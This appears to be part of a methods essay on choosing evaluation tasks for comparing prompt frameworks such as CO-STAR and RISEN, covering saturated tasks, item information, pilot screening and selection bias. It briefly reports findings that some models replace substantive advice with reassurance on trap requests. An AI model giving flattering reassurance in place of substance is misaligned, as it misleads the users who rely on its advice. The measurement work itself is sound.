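Two outside raters reached a kappa of 0.89 on goal fidelity, compared with 0.006 for GA in Peng's study. The true contrast is smaller because the 0.89 is a kappa that gives credit for near misses. Each scenario came with a written goal and its constraints, and the raters had detailed instructions with worked examples. This guidance probably improved agreement more than having four levels instead of five. The top level still requires only a usable reply, so this scale would saturate as easily as GA on easy tasks.

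### Tasks that every method passes

If every method gets a 5 on a task, that task's scores can't help to rank them. Statistical models of test questions extend this to tasks that nearly everyone passes. As *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains, a question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of those taking the test. For otherwise similar pass-or-fail tasks, the information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate:

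| Pass rate | Information, compared with a 50% pass rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 4% |
| 100% | 0% |

By this measure, about 25 tasks with a 99% pass rate provide as much information as one with a 50% pass rate. In the threshold model, tasks that lower both methods' latent quality by two standard deviations separate the methods as well as the stricter rubric did, if the difference between them stays the same.

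Deleting easy tasks achieves much less than replacing them. Malaquias Junior and colleagues removed 34.9% of their criteria, including those that all 16 models passed or all failed, and the average gap between neighboring models rose from 2.22 to 3.26 points. The gap did not grow in number of criteria. It was about 287 of the original 12,920 and about 274 of the remaining 8,408, so the 47% gain in discriminative power that they report comes from the smaller total. One of their filters also removed criteria that the two best models failed and the worst one passed, which tends to confirm the existing ranking.

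Answers to an easy task may still contain information that the score leaves out. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a test of whether the way a model reaches correct answers on saturated questions predicts its performance on harder ones. For GA, the equivalent would be to look more closely at the outputs that scored 5, as pairwise judging does.

### Harder for which methods?

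A task that is hard for some systems may be easy for others. Ariel and Laban wrote 65 ordinary requests for advice and 130 "traps", in which a fact makes the obvious answer wrong. On the ordinary requests, 14 of 18 models never replaced substance with reassurance. On the traps, failure rates ranged from 0% to 37.7%, so the harder tasks separated the models, although five had no failures and remained tied.

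A different kind of task separated some of those five. In 35 scenarios the user wanted only emotional support, and the mistake was to offer unrequested solutions. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had no failures on the traps, but DeepSeek-V3 made this mistake in 22.9% of the emotional-support scenarios, while Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. When two prompting methods tie on hard reports, a researcher might therefore learn more from a new type of task than from an even harder report.

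Predicting difficulty is also unreliable. Ariel and Laban graded each scenario's difficulty before they tested the 18 models. For traps that also involved distress, the failure rate rose from 3.0% on the "obvious" ones to 19.3% on the "subtle" ones. For traps without distress, it stayed between 7.6% and 9.2% at every grade.

### Choosing tasks in a pilot

A pilot study can measure each task's difficulty and discrimination. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) defines difficulty by the average share of the maximum score, and discrimination by whether systems that do well on the task also do well on the rest of the test. Some questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, had discrimination near or below zero. A hard task with such low discrimination may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, and it adds noise instead of information.

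Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, ran such a pilot. Five systems answered 71 tasks designed to be difficult, with false premises, conflicting requirements or strict limits on format and length. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 5, and Anand kept the 38 tasks on which the systems' scores varied most. GPT-4.1 then took no part in the main study, so no judge scored tasks that it had helped to choose. (A checklist version of the scoring separated the systems about four times less well in the pilot, another sign that itemising doesn't guarantee sharper distinctions.)

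In the main study, differences between systems accounted for 16.6% of the variation in scores on the selected tasks, compared with about 4.5% on MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot questions. The share was slightly higher, at 19.2%, on Arena-Hard, a public set that Anand hadn't screened.

Another of Anand's results matters more for comparing prompts. The systems were 14 models, each with three prompt configurations. The choice of configuration accounted for 55.7% of the variation between systems on MT-Bench but none of it on the selected tasks. The pilot had found tasks that separate models, but those tasks did not separate prompts. When Anand restricted the comparison to ten leading models, the selected tasks also lost most of their ability to separate systems, whose share of the variation fell to 1.9%.

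A pilot for CO-STAR and RISEN should therefore vary the prompts and keep the model fixed. Plain requests are a poor guide to difficulty, because in Peng's three-framework experiment CO-STAR lost only one point on the business tasks that were hardest for plain requests. A long, detailed request without a template would be a better test. If it gets a 5 on nearly every run of a task, the frameworks probably will too.

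### Tasks chosen against one method

Suppose CO-STAR and RISEN each score below 5 on a random 10% of 200 tasks. A researcher who wants a harder test keeps the 20 tasks where CO-STAR scored below 5. On those tasks, CO-STAR gets no 5s and RISEN gets about 18, even though the methods are equally good.

Generating new outputs fixes this if the failures were bad luck, since both methods would then get a 5 about 90% of the time. It doesn't help if CO-STAR failed for a lasting reason. Perhaps the 20 tasks need a clear sequence of steps, and CO-STAR has no field for that. The test has no tasks that depend on tone, where RISEN might have failed.

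In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared 18 language models. They used one model at a time to remove easy questions from four existing tests, then scored all the models on the remaining questions. Stronger filtering models left harder questions. On one test, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but none scored above 45% after the strongest filtering. However, the ranking changed with the choice of filtering model, and scores fell most for models built on the same base as the filtering model.

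The filter also kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators disagreed. A GA pilot could likewise select tasks where it is unclear what the user wanted. Having two people check each gold intent and dropping tasks they disagree on would remove some of these.

The safest course is to choose tasks using prompts that aren't in the final comparison. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) does this with models, selecting test questions using one group and checking the shortened test on another. If that isn't possible, a researcher can select tasks by the average score of all the methods, so that no single method's failures decide which tasks stay. The final comparison then needs new outputs, and its results should appear beside those for the unselected tasks. RISEN could beat CO-STAR on hard tasks, while a company that mostly orders simple travel guides would see no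 difference between them.
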